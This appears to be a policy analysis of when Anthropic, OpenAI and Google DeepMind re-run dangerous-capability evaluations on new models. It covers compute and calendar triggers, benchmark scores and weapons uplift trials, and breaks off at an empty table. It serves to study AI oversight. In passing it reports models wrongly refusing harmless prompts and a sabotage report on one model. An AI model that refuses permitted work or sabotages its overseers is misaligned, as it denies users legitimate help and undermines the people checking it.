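
The scores below come from the model card addenda that Anthropic published with the two releases. The table includes Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, because Anthropic said in June that Opus was the model it had previously run its full evaluation protocol on.

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) |
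|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal coding test (fixing bugs and adding features in existing software) | 38% | 64% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified (resolving real GitHub issues) | 22.2% | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| TAU-bench, retail customer service | 45.1% | 62.6% | 69.2% |
| TAU-bench, airline customer service | 34.5% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 50.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% |
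| MATH (mathematical problem solving) | 60.1% | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge and reasoning) | 88.2% | 90.4% | 90.5% |

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published with the June model, describes that model as better, faster and cheaper than Opus. Legal experts who compared the two models' answers preferred the June model's 82% of the time. Anthropic nevertheless said the model "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold" at which the company would run the full protocol. It gave no figure for the increase in effective compute.

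So the fourfold trigger in the 2023 policy didn't catch a clear improvement. The score on Anthropic's internal coding test rose from 38% to 64%, and this matters for safety because Anthropic used similar tasks to test the model's autonomy.

That doesn't prove the measurement was wrong. A model with 3.5 times the effective compute of its predecessor should be noticeably better at most things, and the 2023 policy deliberately allowed that much progress between tests. But Anthropic attributed the gains in risk-related areas to "incremental training and elicitation techniques", and a measure based on pretraining would miss much of what such techniques add. Whichever explanation is right, the compute trigger could already miss such gains before the 2024 revision.

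Anthropic tested the June model anyway, measuring its ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to hack and to act autonomously. It set warning scores in advance, and the model exceeded none of them. If it had, a council including the Responsible Scaling Officer and outside experts would have decided whether the model needed more intensive tests or stronger protections. Anthropic used internal techniques to get answers the model would normally refuse to give, but warned that the results might still understate what a version without safety training could do.

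Anthropic described this testing as worthwhile even if the policy did not formally require it. The compute trigger, the only one the addendum mentions, did not require it, but the three-month trigger may have. The *Claude 3 Model Card*, from March 2024, already contained catastrophic risk assessments, so another round was due by about the time of the June release unless Anthropic had retested Opus in between.

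### What changed in October

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) emphasised coding. The upgraded model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than every other publicly available model, including OpenAI's o1-preview, and had the same price and speed as the June version.

The improvement was uneven. The MMLU score hardly changed. When people chatted with both versions, they preferred the upgrade 61% of the time for analysing documents but only 52% of the time for coding (50% would mean no difference). The SWE-bench result probably differs because that test has the model explore a codebase, run its own code and correct its mistakes before submitting an answer. The upgrade seems to have helped most with that sort of extended work.

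The model could also look at screenshots and operate a computer by moving the cursor, clicking and typing, a new skill that Anthropic called computer use. It completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, compared with 7.8% for the next-best AI system and about 72% for people.

Anthropic then raised the OSWorld score to 22.0% without changing the model, by improving the prompt and allowing 50 steps per task instead of 15. On a high-school mathematics competition, the model scored 16.0% with one answer per problem and 27.6% when Anthropic took the most common of 64 answers. AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, a catalogue entry for the model, lists 53% on SWE-bench Verified, four points above Anthropic's figure. The 2024 policy measured such gains from better elicitation in months.

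Anthropic said little about how it had improved the model. Its *Model Card Addendum*, published on the day of release, attributes the gains in risk-relevant areas to "improvements in training and elicitation techniques". The addendum gives the same knowledge cutoff, April 2024, for both versions, though this alone would not show that they share a pretrained model, because a developer can train a new model on old data. The price and speed were also unchanged, and the loss figures Kaplan published two years later are nearly the same for the two versions. Anthropic most likely did more post-training on the same pretrained model, or on a very similar one.

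### Applying the four triggers

| Trigger | Did it call for a new round by October 22? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: fourfold effective compute | Probably not | Inferred from test scores; the multiple is unpublished |
| 2023: three months | One round fell due between the June and October releases. Another was due only if the last round ended before July 22 | The first part is known; the second depends on an unpublished date |
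| 2024: fourfold effective compute | Almost certainly not | Anthropic's statement, supported by the later loss figures; the multiple is unpublished |
| 2024: six months | Only if the last comprehensive assessment ended before April 22 | Depends on an unpublished date; probably not |

The 2024 compute trigger is the easiest to apply, because it counted only improvements in the pretrained model. Anthropic had said the June model was less than fourfold above Opus in effective compute. If the October model shared the June model's pretraining, its multiple was the same, even though the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.4% to 49.0%.

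The 2023 definition is harder to apply because, read literally, it also counted fine-tuning. Anthropic said in May 2024 that it compared each model with the last one it had tested, so the comparison here is with the June version or something later. The log-odds conversion from the earlier worked example can turn test scores into a rough ceiling on the gain. On Anthropic's internal coding test, the log-odds of success rose by 1.06 from Opus to the June model and by 0.69 from June to October. If the first rise corresponded to less than a fourfold increase in compute, the second corresponded to an increase of less than 4^(0.69/1.06), or about 2.5 times.

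On SWE-bench Verified the two rises were 0.56 and 0.65, which gives a ceiling of about fivefold. This calculation assumes that the June model was under fourfold on each test separately, but Anthropic said this only of its overall measure. The true multiples could be lower than these ceilings, which come from coding tests, where the model improved far more than it did on MMLU. An average over several fields would probably have been below fourfold.

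The choice of baseline could have reversed that answer. The log-odds on the internal coding test rose by 1.06 from Opus to the June model and by 1.76 from Opus to the October model. If the June model was equivalent to 2.4 times the compute of Opus on that test, the October model was equivalent to 2.4^(1.76/1.06), or about 4.3 times. The two upgrades together would then have exceeded the fourfold threshold, though neither did alone. The baseline in the 2024 policy accounts for such cumulative gains, but the compute trigger excluded post-training, which probably produced most of this improvement.

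### When was the last full assessment?

Whether the calendar triggers were met depends on which earlier round of testing counts as a "comprehensive assessment." That term dates from October 2024, so Anthropic did not use it for any of the candidate rounds when it ran them.

| Round taken as the last full one | Three-month trigger on October 22 | Six-month trigger on October 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, dated by its March 2024 model card | Due since June | Due since September |
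| Claude 3 Opus, dated by its May 2024 evaluations report | Due since August | Not due until November |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested by June 20, 2024 | Due since September 20 at the latest | Not due until December |
| A later round, between mid-July and mid-October 2024 | Due only if the round ended before July 22 | Not due until January 2025 or later |

The evidence for a later round is indirect. In its compliance review of October 15, Anthropic wrote that its most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline, but it didn't give a date or name the model. It reported no other late round. The most recent round probably ended after July 15, because otherwise the next one would already have been overdue when the review came out. It may have been the testing of the upgraded model, which Anthropic completed before release.

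The review also refers to an internal Capability Report, the document that follows a comprehensive assessment, which makes it more likely that Anthropic regarded the latest round as comprehensive. This is uncertain, however, because Anthropic found the old interval ambiguous. If it counted from the end of one round to the start of the next, the last completed round could have been the one in June.

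The two calendar triggers disagree only if the last full round ended between April 22 and July 22. If it ended earlier, both required a new assessment by the October release, and if it ended later, neither did. The June tests fall inside that window, and the simplest argument that Anthropic loosened the rule is based on them. It holds that four months after its last round of tests, the company released a much better coding model, which the old policy would have required it to test and the new one did not.

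This example is fair only if the June round was the last, and the compliance review suggests that it wasn't. The old rule was also less demanding than the example implies. In May 2024 Anthropic described it as retesting its most capable model every three months, which doesn't require testing before each release. Anthropic could have finished a round in late September, improved the model for another three weeks and released it on October 22 without breaking the rule.

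In the October addendum, Anthropic said that the new models "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol described in our Responsible Scaling Policy". If the Opus tests reported in March were the last comprehensive assessment, this was wrong under the new policy, because more than six months had passed. The statement makes sense if there was a later full round, or if Anthropic checked only the compute trigger, as it appears to have done in June, when it used the same phrase, "full evaluation protocol". The addendum cites the new policy but doesn't name either of its triggers.

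### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic tested the upgraded model before releasing it, whether or not the policy required it to, in the same three areas as in June. For weapons, it ran automated tests of knowledge, measured how much the model helped non-experts with relevant tasks, and had people try to draw out dangerous information. For hacking, it had the model find and exploit planted weaknesses in capture-the-flag exercises, which covered topics such as web security, cryptography and reverse engineering. For autonomy, it gave the model software engineering tasks as an early indicator of more worrying abilities.

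The model did better than its predecessor in all three areas. Anthropic judged that the model still did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also said that it used better threat models and stronger elicitation than for earlier releases.

Anthropic had to consider computer use separately because no earlier Claude model had a score for comparison. It examined whether the skill created new catastrophic risks and concluded that its existing tests were enough. Someone who lacked the knowledge to make a weapon would not gain it from a model's ability to operate a computer. A novice hacker might find it easier to run existing tools, but would probably still lack the expertise to pose an extreme threat. Computer use also did not seem necessary for the software engineering ability that Anthropic was using as its indicator of autonomy. This was a sensible response to a new ability, but none of the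 four triggers would have prompted it, since they are based on compute and elapsed months.

Changes in behaviour also don't count towards the triggers. On one dataset, the model correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts, down from 96.4%, and wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless ones, down from 11.0%. But on a second set of harmless prompts, wrong refusals rose from 1.7% to 4.3%, so the model had not simply become less cautious. Anthropic's testers found that it gave harmful answers slightly less often overall than the June version.

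It is unclear whether this amounted to a comprehensive assessment in the policy's sense. The addendum calls the tests "comprehensive safety evaluations", then says a page later that the models did not trigger the full protocol. Both statements can be true if Anthropic ran thorough tests voluntarily. But the addendum lacks the forecast of further improvement that the 2024 policy required, and its discussion of threats is mostly about computer use. Anthropic may have done the rest of the assessment internally.

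The US and UK AI safety institutes also tested the model jointly before release, and the US institute published a technical report on the evaluation on November 19 (US AISI, 2024). Anthropic said that METR had also assessed the model independently. Given this much testing, a critic could not fairly say that the new policy had let the model go untested.

### What the public could tell

The October addendum lists the kinds of danger Anthropic tested for and gives Anthropic's conclusion that the model was ASL-2. The AI Agent Index entry, compiled by outsiders, records the same conclusion, along with the institutes' involvement. The addendum gives detailed scores for customer service and chart reading but none for the weapons and hacking tests, so readers had to trust Anthropic's judgement that the results were low enough.

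Readers of the addendum could not tell whether the policy had required the tests, because Anthropic did not publish the effective-compute multiple, the model it had used as its baseline or the date of that model's assessment. In June, Anthropic had at least said which trigger it was applying. The October addendum did not mention either of the two conditions that applied by then.

Gaps like this leave outsiders guessing from what a company omits. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Stein-Perlman (2024) called the June release's addendum a "mini model card" and concluded that the UK institute had probably had only shallow access to the model, partly because he thought Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. In October, anyone checking the six-month trigger had to make a similar inference from a remark about a deadline missed by three days.

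The addendum could have settled the matter with one more sentence that named the last model to have a comprehensive assessment, gave the date of that assessment, and stated that the new model was less than fourfold above it in effective compute. Confidentiality is not much of an obstacle, because Anthropic had already disclosed in June that a model was below the fourfold threshold, and competitors would learn very little from the date of a past safety test.

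## How the standard was applied to later Claude models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it named the model it was comparing against, stated both triggers and gave its finding on each. This was most of the information missing from the October 2024 addendum. Anthropic explained its decisions less fully for other models that year.

| Model (2025) | "Notably more capable" standard | Effective-compute figure | Testing under the policy |
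|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February) | Not mentioned in the account of the release decision; no trigger named | None in that account | Full: automated tests, human trials, expert red-teaming, US and UK government testers |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May) | Not mentioned in the account of the release decision; no trigger named | None in that account | Full, with government testing for Opus 4 |
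| Claude Opus 4.1 (August) | Applied; neither trigger met | None | Voluntary; automated tests only |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) | Applied; not met, with no separate finding on each trigger | None with the decision | Broad automated tests; no human trials or outside expert red-teaming on weapons |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October) | Not mentioned in the account of the release decision; no trigger named | None in that account | Automated tests only |
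| Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | The card's abstract calls the policy tests "mandated" but names no trigger | None in the abstract | A set of policy evaluations |

Anthropic cited the standard to explain why Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did not need a full assessment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 did receive full assessments, but Anthropic did not say which trigger required them.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* and its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both describe the company's policy as requiring comprehensive evaluations before it released frontier models. The policy in force required a comprehensive assessment only if a frontier model met the standard. A reader relying on those two cards would have expected a full assessment of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

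The compute trigger probably did not require the full assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to figures Kaplan published in December 2026, the model's loss was nearly the same as that of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months earlier. The calendar trigger required an assessment only if the last one had ended before late August 2024. Anthropic nevertheless gave the model what it called its most rigorous evaluation to date, testing six versions from different points in training. Early testing helped Anthropic adapt its evaluations to the model's new ability to reason at length before answering.

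Opus 4 followed three months later, too soon for the calendar trigger to require a reassessment. Either it had reached the fourfold effective-compute threshold or Anthropic chose to assess it fully anyway.

### Claude Opus 4.1: a small upgrade

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 gives Opus 4 as the baseline, quotes both triggers and reports that the new model met neither. Readers could check the calendar trigger, because less than three months had passed since the release of Opus 4, but not the compute trigger, because Anthropic published neither the multiple nor the calculation behind it.

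They did have before-and-after scores, which the October 2024 addendum lacked for the weapons and hacking tests. Higher is better in every row below.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 (average) | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| First long virology task | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
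| Creative biology questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Speeding up low-level AI code (best result) | 72.7x | 58.5x |
| Speeding up language-model training (average best result) | 2.99x | 2.84x |
| Text-based reinforcement learning task (best score) | 0.625 | 0.425 |

These scores support Anthropic's finding. The log-odds of success rose by 0.18 on the software problems and 0.23 on the hacking challenges. At the rate in the earlier invented example, where a fourfold increase in compute adds 0.5, those gains correspond to about 1.6 and 1.9 times the compute. The real rate for these tests is unknown, but either gain would indicate a fourfold increase only if the rate were less than half the one in the example. Several of the AI research scores fell.

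One of the apparent declines was partly a result of the lighter testing. In August, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had done slightly worse than Opus 4 on the second virology task. A month later, in its card for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic attributed the lower score to testers not having used a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. This was an elicitation failure of the kind Anthropic had promised to track after its 2024 review. It almost certainly didn't change the outcome for Opus 4.1, but weak elicitation makes improvement look smaller, which is a particular problem in a check meant to show that a model has barely improved.

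Anthropic ran no human trials or expert red-teaming for Opus 4.1, and it skipped one of its two suites of AI research tests. It also arranged no new government testing because it considered the Opus 4 results still relevant. It generated 1,160 simulated conversations with each model to look for unexpected changes in behaviour. The clearest difference was that Opus 4.1 cooperated with serious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4.

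Mowshowitz concluded in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that the finding had made the whole system card and testing process optional. For the policy's tests, that is a fair reading of the rule, because Anthropic could have released Opus 4.1 without running any of them and still complied.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5: a larger one

Sonnet 4.5 is a better example for critics of the standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports substantial improvements over earlier Anthropic models in areas such as reasoning and mathematics. The model also beat Opus 4.1 on many of the tests Anthropic used to judge danger. Anthropic found that it "did not meet" the standard, but gave no effective-compute multiple and did not explain how it reached this conclusion.

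The Sonnet 4.5 system card did not name the baseline either. Under the policy, it should have been Opus 4, because Opus 4.1 had never had a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic explained its choice of safeguards by comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed little, so using the wrong one would matter only if Sonnet 4.5 was close to the "notably more capable" threshold.

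Sonnet 4.5 may have been close to the threshold. It came out a little over four months after Opus 4. At the average pace in Anthropic's 2024 estimate, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.4 in that time from pretraining alone, or 3.5 with post-training included. Anthropic's finding is therefore plausible, especially under the policy's narrow definition, but this particular model may have improved by more or less than the average.

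The biology results were mixed. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.88 on the second virology task, against a previous best of 0.75, and 0.89 on the first, against 0.85. It scored 39.7% on a set of virology questions with images, slightly below Opus 4.1's 42.9%. If the log-odds on the second task rose with compute at the rate in the invented example, that gain alone would correspond to about 12 times the compute. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true rate, so this isn't an estimate for Sonnet 4.5, but it again shows how much the choice and weighting of tests could matter.

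Anthropic had a good reason not to repeat the most expensive tests, human trials of whether the model could help a novice make a weapon, on Sonnet 4.5. It gave the model the same ASL-3 safeguards that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 already had, and the trials would have had little effect on that decision. Anthropic still had to determine whether Sonnet 4.5 needed ASL-4 safeguards, so it ran automated tests, and the model stayed below the relevant warning levels.

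The weakness of this approach is that it compares each model with the one before. Anthropic acknowledged this problem when discussing its creative biology questions, which had no clear passing score, so it looked for a large improvement over earlier models. It warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold, and did not treat the result as strong evidence that the model was safe. The fixed baseline in the 2024 policy guarded against the same mistake, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic applied it to Sonnet 4.5.

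### Claude Haiku 4.5 and the end of the six months

A model can also need testing because of the safeguards its developer wants to use. Haiku 4.5 was smaller and weaker than Anthropic's best models, so it was very unlikely to be "notably more capable" than Opus 4. But Anthropic wanted to release it under ASL-2, so the company had to show that the model didn't need the stricter protections already on Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 describes the policy as requiring tests to determine which safeguards a model needs, and doesn't mention the retesting triggers.

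The tests were again automated, and Anthropic arranged no government testing because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model. The key comparison was with Sonnet 4, which already had ASL-2 safeguards. Haiku 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4 on the first virology task (0.76 against 0.60) and much worse on the second (0.17 against 0.58). Anthropic judged that the results as a whole ruled out the need for ASL-3.

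Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, six months and two days after Opus 4. It had already released three models since its last full assessment, in May. If the assessment of Opus 4 was still the most recent, the calendar trigger required a new one regardless of the compute multiple. Consistent with this, Anthropic described its policy evaluations for Opus 4.5 as "mandated", though it used similar language about other models.

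### What a full assessment added

Anthropic tested all of these models before release, so in 2025 the standard affected how thoroughly it tested them more than whether it tested them. As a rough measure, Anthropic's policy evaluations took up 37 pages for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together, about 25 for Sonnet 4.5 (plus a separate chapter on hacking), six for Opus 4.1 and four for Haiku 4.5.

The human trials were the largest omission from the lighter rounds. For the May 2025 assessment, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42% and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Dividing the scores of the groups with a model by 25% gives an "uplift" of about 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8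 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It considered the Opus 4 result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

That trial helped Anthropic decide to give different safeguards to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which were released on the same day. The first virology task, an automated test, also separated the two models, with scores of 0.83 for Opus 4 and 0.55 for Sonnet 4. But an automated score is only indirect evidence of how much a person gains from using the model, which a trial measures directly.

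Human trials are not very stable measurements either. In February 2025, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By May, after the consulting firm Deloitte updated the scoring rubric, the figure for the same model was 1.53. A company comparing a new model with one it tested six months earlier may have to regrade the old results first.

A full assessment also involved more people. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, one internal team wrote a report on the model's capabilities and a second team wrote a critique of the report. Both documents then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teams went through several rounds of reports and critiques because the first results were hard to interpret. In its account of the Sonnet 4.5 decision, Anthropic mentions the officer's oversight but not a critique by a second team.

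The standard does not explain all these differences, since Anthropic would probably have tested a minor upgrade less thoroughly than a new generation under any policy. It had the most practical effect on Sonnet 4.5, a substantial new model that did not have to go through the full process. Anthropic ran extensive tests instead, but it was free to run fewer.

### The 2026 models: leaps and rankings

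Just before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly ahead of Opus 4.5. Deciding that Opus 4.6 was far enough ahead was one of Anthropic's first judgments without an effective-compute multiple, and when it announced the report, it did not explain how it had decided. Outsiders had little reason to object, since the decision led to an extra publication.

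The clearest example of a large improvement after the rewrite was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks compared with Opus 4.6. Such a model should count as "significantly more capable" under any reasonable reading of the phrase.

For several later models Anthropic made a different kind of comparison, ranking them against its best existing model:

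- Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic, although it was somewhat better than its predecessor on most hacking tests.
- In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, the company found that the model did not advance the frontier set by its Opus- and Mythos-class models.
- Sonnet 5.5 was not more capable than the most advanced Claude models, Anthropic reported, and did worse than Opus 5.5 on most of its tests.

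This kind of ranking doesn't require an effective-compute multiple. If a new model is weaker than one whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, it can't be significantly more capable than every model Anthropic has analysed. The lack of a multiple matters when a model moderately advances the frontier, because people could disagree about whether the gain is significant.

Ranking models by overall ability can miss a gain in one dangerous field. It also lets a single very strong model raise the threshold for all the others. Opus 4.8 could have been far better than Opus 4.6 without triggering a reassessment, as long as it stayed below Mythos Preview. This makes sense if Anthropic's analysis of the stronger model covers how people will use the weaker one, but less so if the two models have different users or safeguards, or behave differently.

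Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 posed very low alignment risk, but more than earlier Sonnet models had. The trigger for publicly deployed models depends only on capability, not behaviour, so an increase in alignment risk would not have met it. Anthropic reported the increase in the system card anyway.

Whether a model meets the new standard matters much less because Anthropic publishes a system card with each release. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires only a public analysis of the relevant risks of a model that meets the standard, and a system card can contain that analysis. These cards can be very long. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, noted that Opus 4.8 came with a 244-page card only six weeks after Opus 4.7. While Anthropic keeps publishing such cards, calling a model "significantly more capable" may not require it to do anything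 extra. The wording would become important if Anthropic stopped publishing them or made them much shorter.

Anthropic has not replaced the fourfold multiple in the policy with another number. But within two months of dropping the multiple, it was using a possible replacement, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which a correction to the Mythos Preview card in April 2026 mentions.

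### Outside checks on Anthropic's judgment

One concern in GovAI's analysis of version 3.0 also applies to the "significantly more capable" standard, though GovAI does not discuss that standard. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which GovAI compares to grading its own homework. Version 3.0 required independent review of a Risk Report only if the report both covered a "highly capable" model and was significantly redacted. GovAI considers "highly capable" a very high bar. The review does not cover a decision that a new model needs no separate analysis, unless that decision appears in the next Risk Report.

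GovAI first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mostly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI became more positive after closer study, partly because Risk Reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use. The 2025 system cards generally described models at the time of their release, so the public learned little from them about stronger models still inside the company. GovAI thinks that whether the new policy is an improvement depends on how Anthropic carries it out. Anthropic has since allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review, so a review no longer depends entirely on the company's view of the model and the redactions.

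## What other developers and regulators use as a trigger

Two of Anthropic's main competitors also once tied their tests to a multiple of effective compute. OpenAI chose a twofold increase in December 2023, and Google DeepMind chose a sixfold increase in May 2024. Both had dropped their multiples by September 2025, before Anthropic removed its own in February 2026. All three now judge case by case whether a model has changed enough to need reassessment, and the European and Californian rules work in much the same way.

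### Twofold, fourfold and sixfold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing its models "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any "major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI did not define effective compute or name a baseline. It set no calendar trigger for the tests, though the team that ran them had to report to the company's leaders and board every month.

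OpenAI's trigger, a doubling of effective compute, required more frequent testing than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. Suppose a training run ends at 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested. OpenAI would have had to test at about 2, 4, 8 and 16 times, Anthropic under its 2023 rule at 4 and 16 times, and Google DeepMind only at 6 times. At the average pace of pretraining in Anthropic's 2024 estimate, the compute triggers alone would have required about 3.6 rounds of testing a year at OpenAI, 1.8 at Anthropic and 1.4 at Google DeepMind.

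The clause about breakthroughs could also cover progress that a pretraining measure misses. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique, revise their forecasts to show that a model still in training will probably reach the highest level of hacking risk within six months, and ask for an urgent review. That discovery would not have counted toward Anthropic's 2024 compute trigger. However, OpenAI never explained how large a breakthrough had to be to count as "major".

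In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said it was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It defined effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, data, algorithms and compute. It estimated that a sixfold rise meant a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. This is consistent with the standard formula for training compute, in which a sixfold rise makes a model √6, or about 2.4, times larger if parameters and data grow equally and nothing else changes.

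Google DeepMind also planned a safety buffer, with warning tests designed to go off before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. The buffer was the same size as the interval between tests, which gives a margin of 1, compared with 1.5 in Anthropic's 2023 policy. A model that just missed the warning at one test could reach the dangerous level by the next. If it also had nearly three months of fine-tuning, worth a factor of about 1.3 at Anthropic's estimated rate, its total gain would be almost eightfold.

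So having a number did not make the rule strict or satisfy critics. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* criticizes the version of the framework that contained the sixfold rule. The rule may also have had little use, because Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and only aimed to have it working by early 2025.

The three multiples do not seem to come from any common standard. METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) under its earlier name, ARC Evals, in the same month as Anthropic's first policy. The METR document asks developers to catch early warning signs "promptly", but it gives no interval and lists test frequency among the many details that still needed work. It counts prompting, tools and fine-tuning as part of "scaling", so in METR's view a rule that covered only pretraining would have been incomplete from the start.

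### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, contains no compute multiple. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) describes the changes as the first since OpenAI unveiled the framework, so the twofold rule lasted 16 months. The framework now applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. OpenAI gives four examples:

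- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agent, including one for internal use, that substantially advances what its systems can do
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it
- a minor update or smaller copy of a model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

Every model in scope goes through automated tests before deployment. An internal Safety Advisory Group can request slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, and decides whether a doubtful case is in scope. The last example on the list is hard to apply because someone has to test an update to learn that it is unexpectedly capable, and the framework doesn't specify that first test.

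OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training and release them more often, so it needed tests that could keep up. This is the closest any of the three developers has come to giving a reason for abandoning a compute trigger, but OpenAI used the point to argue for automated testing. The twofold rule doesn't appear in its list of 12 key changes, though the list does include giving safety drills a lower priority.

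OpenAI has since shown that a developer can catch a large jump without an effective-compute multiple. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that a few days of internal tests had left the company unable to rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on August 18. By then the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident, and was holding back its largest planned run. It also said it would revise the framework. But Astra was an easy case because the improvement was so large, and a retesting rule is most useful for upgrades that nobody finds alarming.

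Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on September 22, no longer includes the company's earlier number. It requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and another for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The framework keeps a safety buffer but doesn't specify its size. If progress speeds up and the buffer looks too small, the company may test more often or lower the score that triggers a warning.

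Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, now requires a full assessment of a materially improved later version only if the company also believes that the improvement could undermine the case for regarding the model's risks as acceptable. In 2025 that possibility was the reason for the rule, not a condition of it. The document's list of past changes doesn't mention the new condition, and it gives only dates for the earlier revisions, so it doesn't explain the end of the sixfold rule.

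To apply the new test, Google DeepMind typically compares a model after each post-training run with the last version that had a full assessment. It uses general benchmarks and sometimes a light version of its danger tests. Small gains therefore add up across versions, as they did under Anthropic's 2024 policy. Versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run.

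The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding gains were surely a material increase in performance. If it shared its predecessor's pretraining, Google DeepMind's rule would have required Anthropic to consider whether better coding threatened the argument that the model was safe. Anthropic believed its models were still well short of its thresholds, so it could have concluded that the argument still held and skipped the full assessment. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from a new foundational run, however, Google DeepMind's rule would have required a full assessment regardless of its effective-compute multiple, whereas Anthropic's own rule did not.

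### The EU code and California's SB 53

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) announced a document on May 28 that explains how the company meets the code and California's SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company will carry out a new risk assessment and update a model's safety report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, or a new use that materially raises the risk could each be enough.

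OpenAI must also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It need not update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. Because the first exception depends on the total change since the last update, small improvements in March and May would count together in July.

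SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but it sets no fixed interval for reassessing models. The law lets developers decide what counts as a substantial modification, though large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide. OpenAI's framework gives no numerical threshold.

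Both places use compute to decide which models the rules cover. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, unless he left out some of the training that the law counts. California's definition of a substantial modification doesn't affect models below the threshold.

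### Checking, coverage and cost

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* offers sample wording for another kind of trigger. A developer using it regularly checks that its best models score below fixed limits on general and hazard-related benchmarks, and adopts fuller safety measures once a model exceeds them. The limits are deliberately low because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to danger. This trigger suits a company behind the leaders, but a company already past the limits needs another rule to decide when to test again.

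The table compares whether outsiders can check each rule, whether post-training gains trigger it, and how much work it requires when a model has not changed.

| Rule | Can outsiders check it? | Does it catch post-training gains? | Cost if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
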